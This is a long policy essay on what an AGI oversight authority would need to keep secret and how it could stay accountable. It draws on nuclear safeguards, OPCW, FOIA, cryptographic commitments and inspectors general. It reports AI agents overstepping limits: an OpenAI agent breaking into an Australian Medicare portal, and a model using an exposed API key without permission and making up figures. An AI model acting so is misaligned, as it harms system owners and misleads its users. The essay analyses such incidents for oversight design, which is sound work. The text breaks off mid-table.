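Some of the thirteen remedies that Iran proposed in 2021 would do little to prevent air strikes. An Iranian veto over publication and a "confidential" stamp on every report would mainly affect the public, since the governments that bombed Iran could still read the reports. Limiting the reports to Board members would cut off most of the IAEA's member states, but not the United States, which sits on the Board and could pass them to Israel.

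Iran also asked the agency to brief it on how Iranian information is protected and to let an Iranian delegation see the protections in person. A country that hands over its secrets can fairly ask how they are stored. But if Iran did collect the IAEA's confidential documents, the agency would be showing its security arrangements to a government that had already got past them.

The most useful proposal is a prompt investigation of complaints, including whether former officials can still get into GovAtom. This would take little effort and help settle who is right. The IAEA could publish the number of old accounts it found and closed without revealing anything about Iran. Iran also asked for regular briefings for member states on confidentiality and a section on it in the agency's annual reports, both of which would be just as harmless.

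Hostile governments would learn less from less detailed reports, but Iran wanted to remove far more than its security requires. In its September 2026 note, Iran complained that the latest report had revealed the location and nature of its nuclear stocks without its consent, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *آژانس نمیتواند با نادیده گرفتن تجاوز خواستار اجرای عادی پادمانها شود* (2026). The Board needs to know how much uranium there is and how enriched it is, but it usually doesn't need to know which tunnel the uranium is in.

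## What would an AGI authority have to keep secret?

A report can give a uranium total without naming the tunnel, so that readers get the result but not the sensitive detail behind it. An AGI authority, a public body with power to inspect, license or restrict the most capable AI systems, would constantly have to separate results from sensitive details in the same way. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs at human level across all kinds of thinking. No such authority exists yet, but there are proposals for one, and companies and governments already handle much of the information it would hold.

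### Secrecy in the proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offer the most detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty with commentary. The institute is an American group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

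Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. An Executive Council, at first made up of just those two countries, would oversee a technical body that tracks AI chips and monitors their use. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Under Article IX, reports to the Executive Council would include information from checks on banned research, while "keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible". Article III lets the Council show sensitive information to other member states it invites to a debate. Article VIII forbids members to share or publish prohibited research. The commentary adds that the technical body should see only what it needs, and not military secrets or users' data that happen to be on the same chips.

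The rule in Article IX is even vaguer than paragraph 5 of the nuclear model agreement. The draft's list of definitions omits "sensitive", and it names only a council of two governments as a recipient of the reports.

The same institute's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), puts more weight on openness, at least between states. It considers one world where countries deter each other's dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and another where they build an "Off Switch" for halting development. Early agreements to avoid secrecy "may be critical" to both, because otherwise each country would suspect the others of hiding projects. The agenda suggests banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Citizens might learn nothing from this openness between rival governments.

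In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government responded on 10 November with plans for a national AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents.

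Sources differ on how firm Australia's plan for mandatory AI incident reporting is. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report rogue models immediately. But the recommendation the government accepted, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The bill is due in 2027, so the rules on what the regulator may publish probably haven't been written yet.

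The start was not very encouraging. The Australian government published the 18 recommendations of its review but withheld the review itself, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Journalists at his press conference could not read even the recommendations before questioning him, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

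### Eight kinds of information

The periods in this table are rough estimates, and the last column assumes that the authority has checked the facts first.

| Information | Who could misuse it | How long it stays dangerous | What the authority could still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with enough chips to run the model | Until equally capable models are free to download | Test results, and the amount of computing used in training |
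| Training methods | Rival companies and states | Until rivals find the same method | Whether the developer used only permitted methods |
| Data-centre locations | Saboteurs and hostile armed forces | As long as the building is in use | How many sites and chips inspectors checked |
| Dangerous-capability results | Thieves choosing what to steal, and rival states | Often only until the model's release | Scores, without the prompts or the working attack |
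| Unpatched software flaws | Any hacker, human or AI | Until the owner fixes the flaw | A count at once, and details after the fix |
| Security weaknesses at an AI company | Spies, thieves and dishonest employees | Until the company fixes them | Whether the company met the required standard |
| Incident reports | Copycats | Usually days or weeks | What the system did and whom it affected |
| Whistleblower evidence | An employer looking for the source | Years, as the person may stay in the industry | The allegation, if enough people could have made it |

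How quickly weights and training methods go out of date depends partly on what the authority does. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. On that estimate, an American training secret stays useful for about half a year today. But the treaty they propose would stop everybody, so nobody would catch up, and a method that competitors would otherwise have rediscovered within months could stay dangerous for decades. An authority that halted progress would therefore have to keep its secrets much longer than one that only inspected.

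Methods are also difficult to keep secret, because it is hard to ban one without disclosing it. Under the draft, each country's agency would tell researchers which kinds of work are restricted. A broad category, such as research that makes training much cheaper, would reveal little, but a precise description of a forbidden shortcut would reveal it to everyone who hadn't yet thought of it.

The treaty partly avoids this problem with a list of *approved* techniques, the only ones it would allow in training runs above 10²² operations. The authority could publish that list in full. Smaller runs could still use techniques that aren't on it, so the problem remains for them.

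Even a pass or fail result can help thieves. If the authority announced that a company had failed its security inspection, they would know which company to target first. Withholding only the failures wouldn't help, since readers would notice which companies were missing from the list of passes. The authority would have to withhold all the results until the companies that failed had fixed the problem.

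### Stolen weights and public models

Stealing an AI model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that determine its behaviour, gives the thief the finished product, whereas a country that steals drawings of an enrichment plant still has to build the plant and find the uranium.

The draft treaty's own limits show how much work the thief avoids. Under the treaty, people could keep up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored buildings. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a training run at the treaty's upper limit would take:

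10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

In practice, training would take longer because chips don't run at full speed. Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to train the model at all. The same 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights, which takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. The thief could be using it the same day. Anyone who already has the chips and the data could also use a stolen training method immediately.

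The theft of weights is also harder to notice than the theft of uranium, because copying weights leaves the original in place, whereas a missing drum of uranium leaves a gap in the accounts. Together these points make the case for secrecy stronger for weights than for almost anything in the IAEA's files.

The case for keeping test results secret is often weaker for AI models than for nuclear plants, because anyone with an account can test a released chatbot, while the public can't take swabs inside an enrichment plant. If a model will explain how to attack a company's network, criminals can find that out by asking it. Secrecy would mostly keep the official result from people who don't have the time or skill to run the test themselves.

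This applies only to publicly available models. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one, without the typical safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Outsiders could not have learned what it might do by testing public chatbots. An authority would therefore have the most information unavailable to the public about unreleased models and models with their safeguards switched off. Thieves would also most want information about these models.

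### Do the nuclear reasons carry over?

The fear that states will refuse inspections applies to a treaty, but much less to a national regulator. A company operating in Australia can't decline an Australian law the way a country can decline an Additional Protocol. A government could stay out of the draft treaty, but members would then deny it AI chips, which discourages staying out. The fear is strongest for military computers. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, so the paper would allow less intrusive checks there.

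Companies can also resist less visibly, by not looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If everything it finds leads to a fine, it might search less widely next time. Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That seems better than secrecy, because it reduces the punishment without hiding the incident.

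Trade secrets are a stronger reason for confidentiality in an AGI authority than they were in nuclear safeguards. The draft treaty suggests placing auditors from the United States and China inside selected high-risk organisations. West Germany and Japan worried about nuclear inspectors from competing countries. Similarly, an American AI company might have to admit a Chinese government auditor, who could memorise a training method and take it home. As with nuclear plants, this concern justifies keeping the methods secret, but not embarrassing facts such as a company's failure to protect its servers.

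The argument for keeping bomb designs secret also applies to model weights and training methods. The developer's consent to publication should count for little, because a company that wants to give away a dangerous model can't consent on behalf of the people who are later attacked with it.

But governments would find it hard to enforce secrecy on researchers who have never worked for them. Scher and colleagues use the American "born secret" rule as their precedent. It restricts certain nuclear information from the start, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A similar rule for AI would also do the public more harm, since outsiders use published research to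 check what AI companies claim about their models.

Hiding locations makes less sense. A large data centre is about as hard to conceal as a power station, and the treaty's inspectors would look for hidden ones through electricity use and chip sales. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats hidden data centres as the danger. Part of the reason for letting rivals know where a data centre is would be to let them sabotage it. A government might hesitate to agree to that after seeing the air strikes on Iran's declared sites. Secrecy about guards, wiring and access codes is much easier to defend.

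An AGI authority would need intelligence tips as much as the IAEA does. The United States and China would also run their own verification alongside the coalition's, so each could share only the evidence that suited it. Carnegie and Carson found the same selective influence in the nuclear case.

Protecting whistleblowers could also require keeping details of their complaints secret. If only five people worked on a training run, an accurate account of what went wrong could identify the source without naming them. The authority might have to describe the complaint so generally that the public learns very little, or wait to publish the details until it can confirm them from other evidence.

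Publicity might also make matters worse, as governments have feared it would with the spread of nuclear weapons. News that one company's unreleased model can do something alarming could push its rivals to catch up, which is a reason to word and time reports of such results carefully.

But keeping AI failures secret can leave other developers unaware of problems they share, which is mostly not a risk with nuclear secrecy. Two companies that train models in similar ways may well get the same misbehaviour, whereas an accounting error in Sweden doesn't make uranium go missing in Japan. OpenAI made this argument when it published six incidents in September 2026, writing that such examples may help other developers identify problems they could meet as their own systems improve (quoted in Financial Express, *Self-generated prompts & deception*).

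### What the public gets now

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes figures on how good they are at hacking. In December 2025, it reported that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. These figures show the public the trend without giving criminals a working attack. However, the Institute relies on agreements with developers to test unreleased models, so it has to keep their goodwill.

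The European Union's AI Act looks more like the nuclear rules. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, and to request only strictly necessary data. But it leaves officials free to issue warnings and has no general ban on publication like the one in paragraph 5.

California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, divides the information between the public and officials:

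- Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They may cut trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of thing they cut and why.
- Reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as are summaries of risks from models that companies use internally.

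From 2027 the office must also publish a yearly summary of the incidents, without names. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has broadly similar rules but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

California's requirement to describe each redaction improves on nuclear practice, because readers at least learn that something is missing. The weak point is the exemption for internal models. Officials keep the information about these models, which no outsider can test, and the public gets reports only on models that anyone can test.

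Beyond what these laws require, companies mostly decide for themselves what incidents to report. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, and admitted that reporting was currently at their discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from 16 September 2026, is the company's attempt at a voluntary standard. Misalignment here means behaviour that doesn't match a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and they include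 any in which OpenAI might have to notify somebody outside the company, so an incident like the one in Australia would have no deadline.

The first six reports show how much a company can publish safely. In one, a model answering a question about a Californian county's earnings figures found an exposed API key (in effect, a password for software) and used it without permission. It failed to get the figures and made some up. Readers can learn a good deal from this account without seeing the key. But OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 May and didn't tell the public until 114 days later. The company also warned that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs, which is what an outsider would most want to know.

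OpenAI's head of alignment research, Kai Chen, argued for publication, saying that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that outsiders can check, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The same article noted that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late.

How a company classifies an incident can determine who hears about it. OpenAI handled its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as a security incident. It treated a separate episode involving a wiki as misalignment and kept quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web responded in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the company had signed one, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose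 AI.

### Eighty-eight days at the Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal test. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one government health agency and turned to the statistics portal of another, Services Australia. It got the server to carry out its instructions without a password, and took both public and non-public files. The portal stayed online for another 88 days.

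| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | OpenAI and, once somebody read the email, Services Australia |

(OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion *by* 12 August, so it may have known slightly earlier.)

An unpatched flaw is one of the best reasons for secrecy. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* keeps the details of flaws reported to the company non-public until there is a fix or other sufficient protection. But that reason holds only if whoever can fix a flaw already knows about it, and for 29 days OpenAI kept the flaw from the only organisation that could fix it.

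OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm to a foreign government wastes everyone's time. But Services Australia began validating the flaw on a Monday and confirmed it by Tuesday. A short warning in August, marked as unconfirmed, would have been enough to get the portal offline.

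During those weeks, another hacker could have found the same hole. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, said AI had cut the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Cybersecurity agencies gave a similar warning, without the figures, in guidance that Cyber Daily reported. Twenty-nine days is about 70 times as long as Burke's 10 hours, though the comparison is a little unfair because nobody had published this flaw and there is no public evidence that anyone else used it.

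The damage seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had reached patients' records. Albanese called the direct implications minor. But the same delay over a flaw in a hospital's computers could have done far more harm, and OpenAI could not be sure in August that nobody else had found the flaw in the Medicare portal.

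Services Australia was also slow. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours until a daily check. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact and told Australia's digital intelligence agency five days after the email arrived. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard after nine days. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notification, apparently without learning of the incident.

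A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour limit from 12 August, Services Australia could have had the warning about 26 days sooner. California's 15-day limit would have saved about 14 days. Neither would have shortened the 54 days it took OpenAI to notice what its agent had done.

Those two laws might not have applied even if the portal had been in the United States. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury, a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer. An agent's theft of statistics from a government website probably doesn't qualify. An authority that copied the definition would receive reports about disasters but few about the near misses that come before them.

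The delay in telling the public was shorter and easier to defend than the delay in telling the owner. Albanese announced the intrusion in late September, after Services Australia had taken the portal offline. Publishing the flaw before 15 September could have attracted attackers. After that date, the main security reason to wait was to check whether the agent had done anything else, and the agency was still checking on 18 September.

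The government was also thinking about its image. After OpenAI published its six incidents, an aide to the responsible minister asked whether the company would announce this one too. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Such a restriction is sensible while engineers are fixing a flaw, but once they have finished, it mainly lets the government choose when voters find out.

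Most of these dates are public only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents, and the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. The documents show who knew what and when. They would not help anyone break into the portal, which has been offline since September.

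## How could an AGI authority answer to the public without publishing its secrets?

Australians know how slowly news of the Medicare intrusion travelled because one senator asked for the emails. An AGI authority would need oversight that doesn't depend on one persistent legislator. To be accountable in Bovens' sense, it would have to answer questions and face consequences, even though some of the evidence would be too dangerous to show to most of the people judging it.

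The authority could publish everything except the dangerous details, or it could show those details to a few trusted people who check them on the public's behalf. Governments have done both for decades, mostly for intelligence, policing and weapons, with mixed results.

### Publishing unless there is a reason not to

The usual rule in arms control is that information stays secret unless someone approves its release. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and investigates chemical attacks, follows this rule. Under the OPCW (2017) confidentiality policy, its Director-General may publish information about a country only if the information is unclassified and the country has requested or agreed to its release.

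Freedom of information laws make disclosure the default. In the United States, anyone can ask a federal agency for a record, and the agency has to release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. If the requester sues, the agency usually has to list what it is withholding and justify each item, and a judge can read the documents in private.

This has forced agencies to release a great deal of information, but it works worst on security matters. Judges tend to defer to the agency, and a reason like "could damage national security" fits almost any document. An agency can also refuse to say whether a record exists at all.

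An AGI authority's written reasons for withholding information should therefore name the harm, who could cause it, and what would end the danger. For example, if the reason is "unpatched flaw in pump software, until the maker issues a fix", somebody can later check whether it still applies. California already requires AI developers to describe what they cut from their published reports, but it would help a lot if they also had to say when the secrecy should end.

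Some of the OPCW's rules are worth copying. A state may not use confidentiality to conceal a violation, and the Director-General has to consider turning information into a less sensitive form before releasing it. He also gives member states yearly figures on the confidential items his staff received, produced and released, and reports any losses. An AGI authority could make such figures public, along with the number of documents it withheld for each reason.

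Fixed release dates are a way to end secrecy that is no longer needed. American classified records of lasting historical value normally become public after 25 years, with exceptions for things like weapon designs and informants. The weakness is that someone can usually postpone the date. A 1992 law required the government to release all its remaining files on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017 unless the president certified that releasing them would do harm. Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed part of the release, and a large batch came out only in March 2025.

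Twenty-five years is too long to keep most AI secrets, since a rival might rediscover a training method in six months. The authority could start by withholding software flaws for 90 days and detailed test results for two years. Who can extend these periods matters more than their length. If the authority has to persuade a judge each time, and publishes the number of extensions, postponing disclosure at least takes some effort.

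The authority could also publish its methods and how well they work. For instance, it could train a hidden dangerous skill into 20 test models and see how many its testers find. If they find 12, the public can read a clean result knowing that the testers catch about 60% of such cases, which is far more useful than a promise that testing is rigorous.

Agencies rarely volunteer such numbers when they are bad. In 2015, American news reports revealed the secret results of tests in which undercover testers got fake bombs and banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The government reassigned the acting head of the screening agency almost at once, which shows why an agency would prefer to keep such a figure to itself.

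An authority could also make its performance figures misleading by planting skills that are easy to find, or by changing the test whenever its score drops. An outside group should choose the planted skills, and the authority should keep reporting the old measure for a few years after it introduces a new one. The IAEA stopped publishing its figures on inspection goals after a similar change of method.

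### How many withheld documents would reviewers need to read?

Publishing a reason for every withheld document doesn't show that the reasons are honest. Somebody with permission has to read the documents to check, and there may be far too many to read.

A random sample goes a surprisingly long way. Suppose that 5% of the withheld documents should have been public. Each document that reviewers pick has a 95% chance of being properly withheld, so the chance that a sample of 59 contains at least one wrongly withheld document is:

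1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95, or about 95%

With 58 documents it is just under 95%. The number hardly depends on the total number of documents, so 59 works about as well for a pile of 100,000 as for one of 2,000. The reviewers could get through the 59 in a week or two.

The arithmetic depends on the choice being truly random and on the authority being unable to swap or edit documents once it knows which ones the reviewers want. Above all, it depends on the reviewers seeing the full list and recognising a wrongly withheld document when they read it.

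Reviewers can miss bad decisions, because judging them requires knowing whether a technical detail is dangerous. If they spot only half of the bad decisions, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 78%, and they need to review 119 documents to get it back to 95%.

An incomplete list is worse. Suppose the authority withholds 1,000 documents, 50 of them wrongly, and leaves 40 of those 50 off the list. The sample of 59 then has only about a 47% chance of including at least one of the remaining ten. If the authority leaves off all 50, the reviewers will find none of them and report favorably. They need to compare the list with something the authority can't easily edit, such as the log of every test its computers ran.

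Sampling is also much better at catching repeated problems than isolated ones. If the authority is hiding one incriminating document among 1,000, a sample of 59 has about a 6% chance of including it. So reviewers should also be able to demand particular documents, for example after a tip from an employee.

### A sealed report with a public fingerprint

Reviewers can't easily stop someone from quietly rewriting a report between their review and its release, but a cryptographic commitment can reveal such changes. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares a commitment to a lockbox whose contents nobody can read or change, and which the owner can later open in public. *Trust but Verify* (2021), a paper on privacy in transport data, describes how to build a commitment from a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters.

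For an AGI authority it would go like this:

1. The authority finishes its report and adds a long random number to it.
2. It runs the two together through the hash function. A common one, SHA-256, gives a string of 64 characters, which serves as the fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprint and keeps the report and the random number secret.
4. On the release date, it publishes the report and the random number.
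5. Anyone can run them through the same function and compare the result with the fingerprint from step 3.

Changing a comma in the report would give a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second report with the same fingerprint as the first. Cryptographers call this property "binding". Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the report either, which they call "hiding".

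The random number prevents guessing. Suppose the report is a standard form, and outsiders know everything in it except a danger score from 0 to 100. Without the random number, someone could fill in the form with each of the 101 possible scores, run each version through the function and see which one matches.

A matching fingerprint proves that the authority released the same file it sealed, but not that the file was accurate. If the testers missed a dangerous skill, or their boss told them to write that the model was safe, the fingerprint of the false report will still match.

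A fingerprint also doesn't prove that the authority released everything. The authority might never have written a report on the worst model. It could also seal two reports on the same day, one with a rating of "dangerous" and one with "safe", and later open whichever one suits it. Numbering the fingerprints and requiring the authority to open every one would prevent that choice, but no mathematical method can stop it from leaving a report unwritten. The authority could also falsely claim to have lost the random number needed to open a seal, so the law would have to treat a seal that it can't open as a violation.

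Redactions cause a more practical difficulty, because if the authority blacks out even one paragraph, the report's fingerprint no longer matches the original's. The authority can avoid this by sealing each part separately and opening only the safe parts, but the opened parts can reveal what the sealed ones contain. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes commitments for records of warheads, in which each update links back to earlier ones. In one of its examples, opening a few fields of an update lets the reader work out the warhead's location in an earlier update that is still sealed.

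The proposal closest to what an AGI authority would need was designed for the secret surveillance orders that American courts issue. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which judges, police and technology companies publish cryptographic commitments to their actions and jointly calculate overall statistics without showing each other the underlying cases. One judge had already suggested a simpler method, releasing basic facts about each case on a paper cover sheet.

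The mathematics behind the commitment prevents the official from publishing a different document later, but it does not force the official to publish anything. New Electronics' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* therefore overstates the commitment by calling it an "iron-clad promise" to publish later. In 2018, according to MIT News, the researchers were exploring a prototype with particular federal judges, so the case for commitments rests on their design rather than on a record of success.

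### Legislators, inspectors general and judges

Legislators are the obvious people to see what the public can't, because voters chose them. The US Senate and House have had intelligence committees since the 1970s. Perhaps the best example of what such a committee can do is the Senate committee's report of more than 6,000 pages on the CIA's brutal interrogation of prisoners after the September 2001 attacks. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which contradicted much of what the CIA had said in public.

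Publishing the summary took two years of argument after the committee approved the report, and the rest is still secret. The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had similar trouble. It sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the general election that December, and it came out in July 2020. Committees like these need a right to publish by a fixed date, because otherwise the government they are checking can choose when their reports come out.

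An inspector general is a permanent investigator inside an agency, with a right to see its files and a duty to report to the legislature as well as to the agency's head. The CIA's own inspector general, for example, confirmed that CIA employees had improperly accessed computers used by the Senate committee's staff. The IAEA's internal reviewers, by contrast, answer to the managers of the department they review.

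An inspector general can do the job only if displeasing their superiors won't get them fired. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An AGI authority's inspector general should probably have a single long term that only the legislature can end early.

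Courts can examine secret evidence too, and they can give orders, which inspectors general normally can't. But judges in secret cases often hear only one side. The American court that approves surveillance of suspected spies rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. The government fixes or withdraws weak applications before the judges decide, so the low number of rejections doesn't prove that the judges approve whatever they are given. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The judges had approved all four applications because nobody involved had a reason to look for the mistakes.

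In some cases, Britain uses "special advocates", lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the person who can't see it. Once they have seen the evidence, they can hardly speak to that person, so they can't ask a simple question that might disprove it. An AGI authority's court could appoint a similar lawyer to argue for publication. This would be easier than defending a suspect, because the lawyer wouldn't need facts from a client, such as an alibi. The judge would still need a technical adviser who doesn't work for the authority or the company.

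All three devices rely on a country having elections and independent courts. The treaty body that Scher and colleagues propose would have no parliament or voters of its own and would answer to a council of two governments. The US Congress could question the American delegates about what they knew and how they voted, but it couldn't make the Chinese delegates appear.

### The commission that waits for a dispute

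The OPCW has a Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality, and Iran wanted the IAEA to have a similar body. The commission has 20 members, four from each of five regions. Governments nominate them, but they serve in a personal capacity for at most three consecutive two-year terms, according to the OPCW. The members for 2023–25 included Reza Najafi, apparently the same diplomat who later defended Iran before the IAEA's Board.

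If a state believes the OPCW has leaked its information, it complains in writing to the Director-General, who has to investigate. If the state is still unhappy after the report and further talks, it can take the dispute to the Commission. The member states' conference can also refer disputes there. The Commission tries mediation first, normally through a committee of five. If that fails, it writes a report on the facts with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only when the dispute is between two states and both have agreed to that beforehand.

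By May 2016, nineteen years after its creation, the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission had "yet to be called upon" (OPCW, 2016). It has rehearsed with mock cases, and in May 2024 it was preparing for another with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which serves as its registry. *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024) assured the members that they were well equipped to do their job "if called upon". The Commission has to report to member states every year, but the OPCW's list of its public documents, *Confidentiality Commission*, includes reports from only its first two meetings, in 1997 and 1998.

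The Commission may have had nothing to settle, or its existence may make everyone more careful, but at least one suitable case seems to have come up. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), in April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly read from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England. He suggested that the poison was a chemical called BZ, not a Novichok nerve agent. A few days later, the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it used to check the laboratories' work.

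Under the OPCW's rules, a government that discloses the organisation's confidential information may be responsible for a breach, and the Commission can hear a dispute about it. No state is publicly known to have asked it to. Governments may not have wanted months of mediation with Russia that would end in a non-binding report.

For an AGI authority, the bigger limitation is that only states can bring disputes, and those disputes are about information that was disclosed. A journalist can't go to the Commission to argue that the OPCW should have published something. An authority that copied the Commission would still need a second body to hear challenges to its secrecy. That body should take complaints from anyone, and its decisions should bind the authority.

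### When insiders disagree

The OPCW's best-known leak was a matter of staff discipline and never became a dispute between states. In April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. Ian Henderson, an OPCW employee, wrote an assessment concluding that two gas cylinders at the site had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that Syrian rebels had staged the attack. The assessment appeared on a website in May 2019. Brendan Whelan, who had written much of an early draft of the OPCW's findings, also campaigned against the final report after leaving the organization.

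The OPCW's March 2019 report found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and in 2023 a separate OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force. So the dissenters, who had seen only part of the evidence, were probably wrong. But the organisation's handling of them convinced very few sceptics.

The Director-General ordered an inquiry into the leak. In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Melono (2020) said she had led it with two outside investigators. The OPCW's published *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) accused both men of deliberate breaches. It said, for example, that Henderson had given university professors a USB drive containing highly protected files and had misled them about who was hiring them. But the inquiry did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the assessment to the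 website.

Whelan appealed to a tribunal of the International Labour Organisation and asked for €350,000. It awarded him €20,000 because the OPCW had not followed due process. The tribunal did not rule on what happened in Douma, though his supporters treated the award as if it had. Al-Bab harshly criticises those supporters, but also argues that the OPCW's secrecy made it vulnerable by letting activists fill the gaps with their own story.

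The OPCW could have reduced those gaps without naming a witness. Its final report did not mention Henderson's conclusion. The OPCW could have added a page reporting that one employee thought the cylinders had been placed by hand and explaining why three outside experts disagreed. This would have revealed very little. An AGI authority should have to publish serious technical dissent in this form, with a reply.

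An AGI authority should also give dissenters a way to report their concerns. American intelligence employees can take an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who passes it on to Congress. In August 2019 one employee complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld the complaint from Congress, but the inspector general told the intelligence committees that it existed. The public could read it by the end of September.

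The route worked then because the inspector general insisted. Trump also demanded to know who the employee was, which would have discouraged the next employee from coming forward. Legal protection should cover anyone who uses the proper route with a reasonable belief, but not someone who hands model weights to a newspaper. The protection should hold even if the belief turns out to be wrong, since an engineer who has seen only a fraction of the files can't be sure.

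Outside evaluators are in a better position than employees because they have other jobs, but their contracts determine whether they can make their findings public. In 1990, Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher in California, finished a study that found cheaper thyroid pills were as good as the leading brand. The brand's maker had paid for the study under a contract that forbade publication without the company's consent. The results did not appear in a journal until 1997.

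An evaluator of AI models should have the opposite contract. It could send a draft to the authority 60 days before publication, and the authority could remove details on a fixed list, such as working attack code, but not the conclusion. The law should also guarantee the evaluator access to the company's next model. Otherwise, everyone in the industry will know that a company can punish a harsh report by choosing a friendlier evaluator.

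### An invented finding, from discovery to release

Suppose an AGI authority is testing an unreleased model from a company called Larkfield. The model finds a flaw in the software that runs the pumps at 400 water companies, and in a simulation it shuts the pumps down. The law governing the authority contains all of the devices above.

| Day | Who learns | What they learn | Who can punish delay |
|---|---|---|---|
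| 0 | The testers and the head of the authority | Everything | The inspector general, who reads the test log, can report them to the legislature |
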